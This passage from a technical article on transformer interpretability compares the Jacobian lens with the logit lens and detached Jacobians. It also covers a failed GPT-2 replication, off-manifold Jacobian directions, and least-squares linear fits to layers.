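$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

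where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average runs over prompts, positions $t$, and positions $t'$ at or after $t$. Multiplying an activation by this matrix, then applying the final normalization and unembedding, gives a ranked list of tokens.

The Jacobian for one prompt combines the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that context. The averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency. In one example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. The lens lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A detached Jacobian keeps the prompt-specific detail that the averaging is meant to remove, so the two matrices serve different purposes.

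The researchers also computed the lens with attention patterns frozen, and their qualitative results didn't change. This suggests that attention's contribution to the missing term has little effect on the lens's word lists after averaging, though it could still be large for an individual prompt.

An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens applies the final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate activation without any correction. On 60 new prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium. It also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which it should be better at finding.

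This replication computed the average from at most 150 text sequences, while the original work used 1,000 prompts, but going from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens. This suggests that a few early positions had distorted the average, plausibly because of massive activations there. The result is a reason to doubt that the Jacobian lens works on every model, but GPT-2 is too small and too different from Claude to settle whether it works on Claude.

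In the online comment that offers the detached Jacobian as an alternative to the lens, Golden also writes that the dimensionality of a representation can be computed exactly because there are no higher-order terms. This is true of the reconstruction at the original input, which is exact. When the input changes, the frozen map omits a first-order term, which is more serious than omitting a higher-order one.

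### Directions that no prompt produces

Ordinary Jacobians also have a weakness. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that activations from real text occupy only a thin surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. A Jacobian includes the response to changes that leave this surface, and the model's behaviour on real text doesn't determine that response.

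Suppose the second coordinate of every real activation is zero. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1+5x_2$ then agree on all real activations, but their Jacobians are (1, 0) and (1, 5). Mackey and colleagues generalize this by proving that, under certain conditions, a smooth function can be changed so that it keeps all its values on the surface containing the real activations while its average Jacobian changes by any chosen matrix. They also retrained a small part of Llama 3.2 3B so that the lens gave different words for one sentence while the model's predictions stayed nearly the same.

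They then asked which directions the lens relies on in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They split each activation locally into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. For Qwen, applying the ordinary lens to only the part along the surface matched or beat applying it to the full activation on all six test sets. But averaging only the parts of the Jacobians that lie along the surface made the lens substantially worse, although they had expected this to work well too. Much of the useful signal came from the perpendicular directions.

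They attribute this to cancellation. In later layers, the matrices along the surface increasingly pointed in different directions from one activation to the next, so their average shrank even though the individual matrices were not unusually small. For example, the rows (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are both large but average to zero. Averaging over many inputs can therefore cancel out a map that accurately describes one of them.

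This gives some support to Golden's argument about discrete prompts, since a true derivative can depend on inputs that never occur. But it doesn't make the frozen map a better predictor for the inputs that do occur.

### One matrix fitted across inputs

A researcher who wants a single linear map for many inputs can fit one directly. For the four inputs in this section's first table, a least-squares fit to $\text{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ gives the row (0.365, 0.711), which predicts 1.442, 1.479, 0.711 and 0.731. None of these is exact. The map with the SiLU branch frozen is exact for two of the four inputs, but its total squared error is 3.12, compared with 1.30 for the fitted row. Most of the frozen map's error comes from the input where $x_1$ is zero.

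If the inputs were normally distributed, the matrix of the best affine fit would equal the average Jacobian, by Stein's lemma. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the two can differ.

In their 2024 work on nearly linear transformers, Razzhigaev and colleagues fitted the step from one layer to the next. The residual connection makes this step easy to predict. If a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream it receives, the identity matrix predicts the new stream with an error of about 10%, whatever the layer computes. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, from March 2026, fitted only the MLP's output, which is a harder test because the score isn't raised by the unchanged stream.

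A fitted matrix's error on inputs that weren't used to fit it measures how well one linear rule describes the layer. A frozen map's reconstruction error on the input it was computed from can't measure this, because it is close to zero by construction. A fair comparison would apply the frozen map from one prompt to other prompts and measure the error on those.
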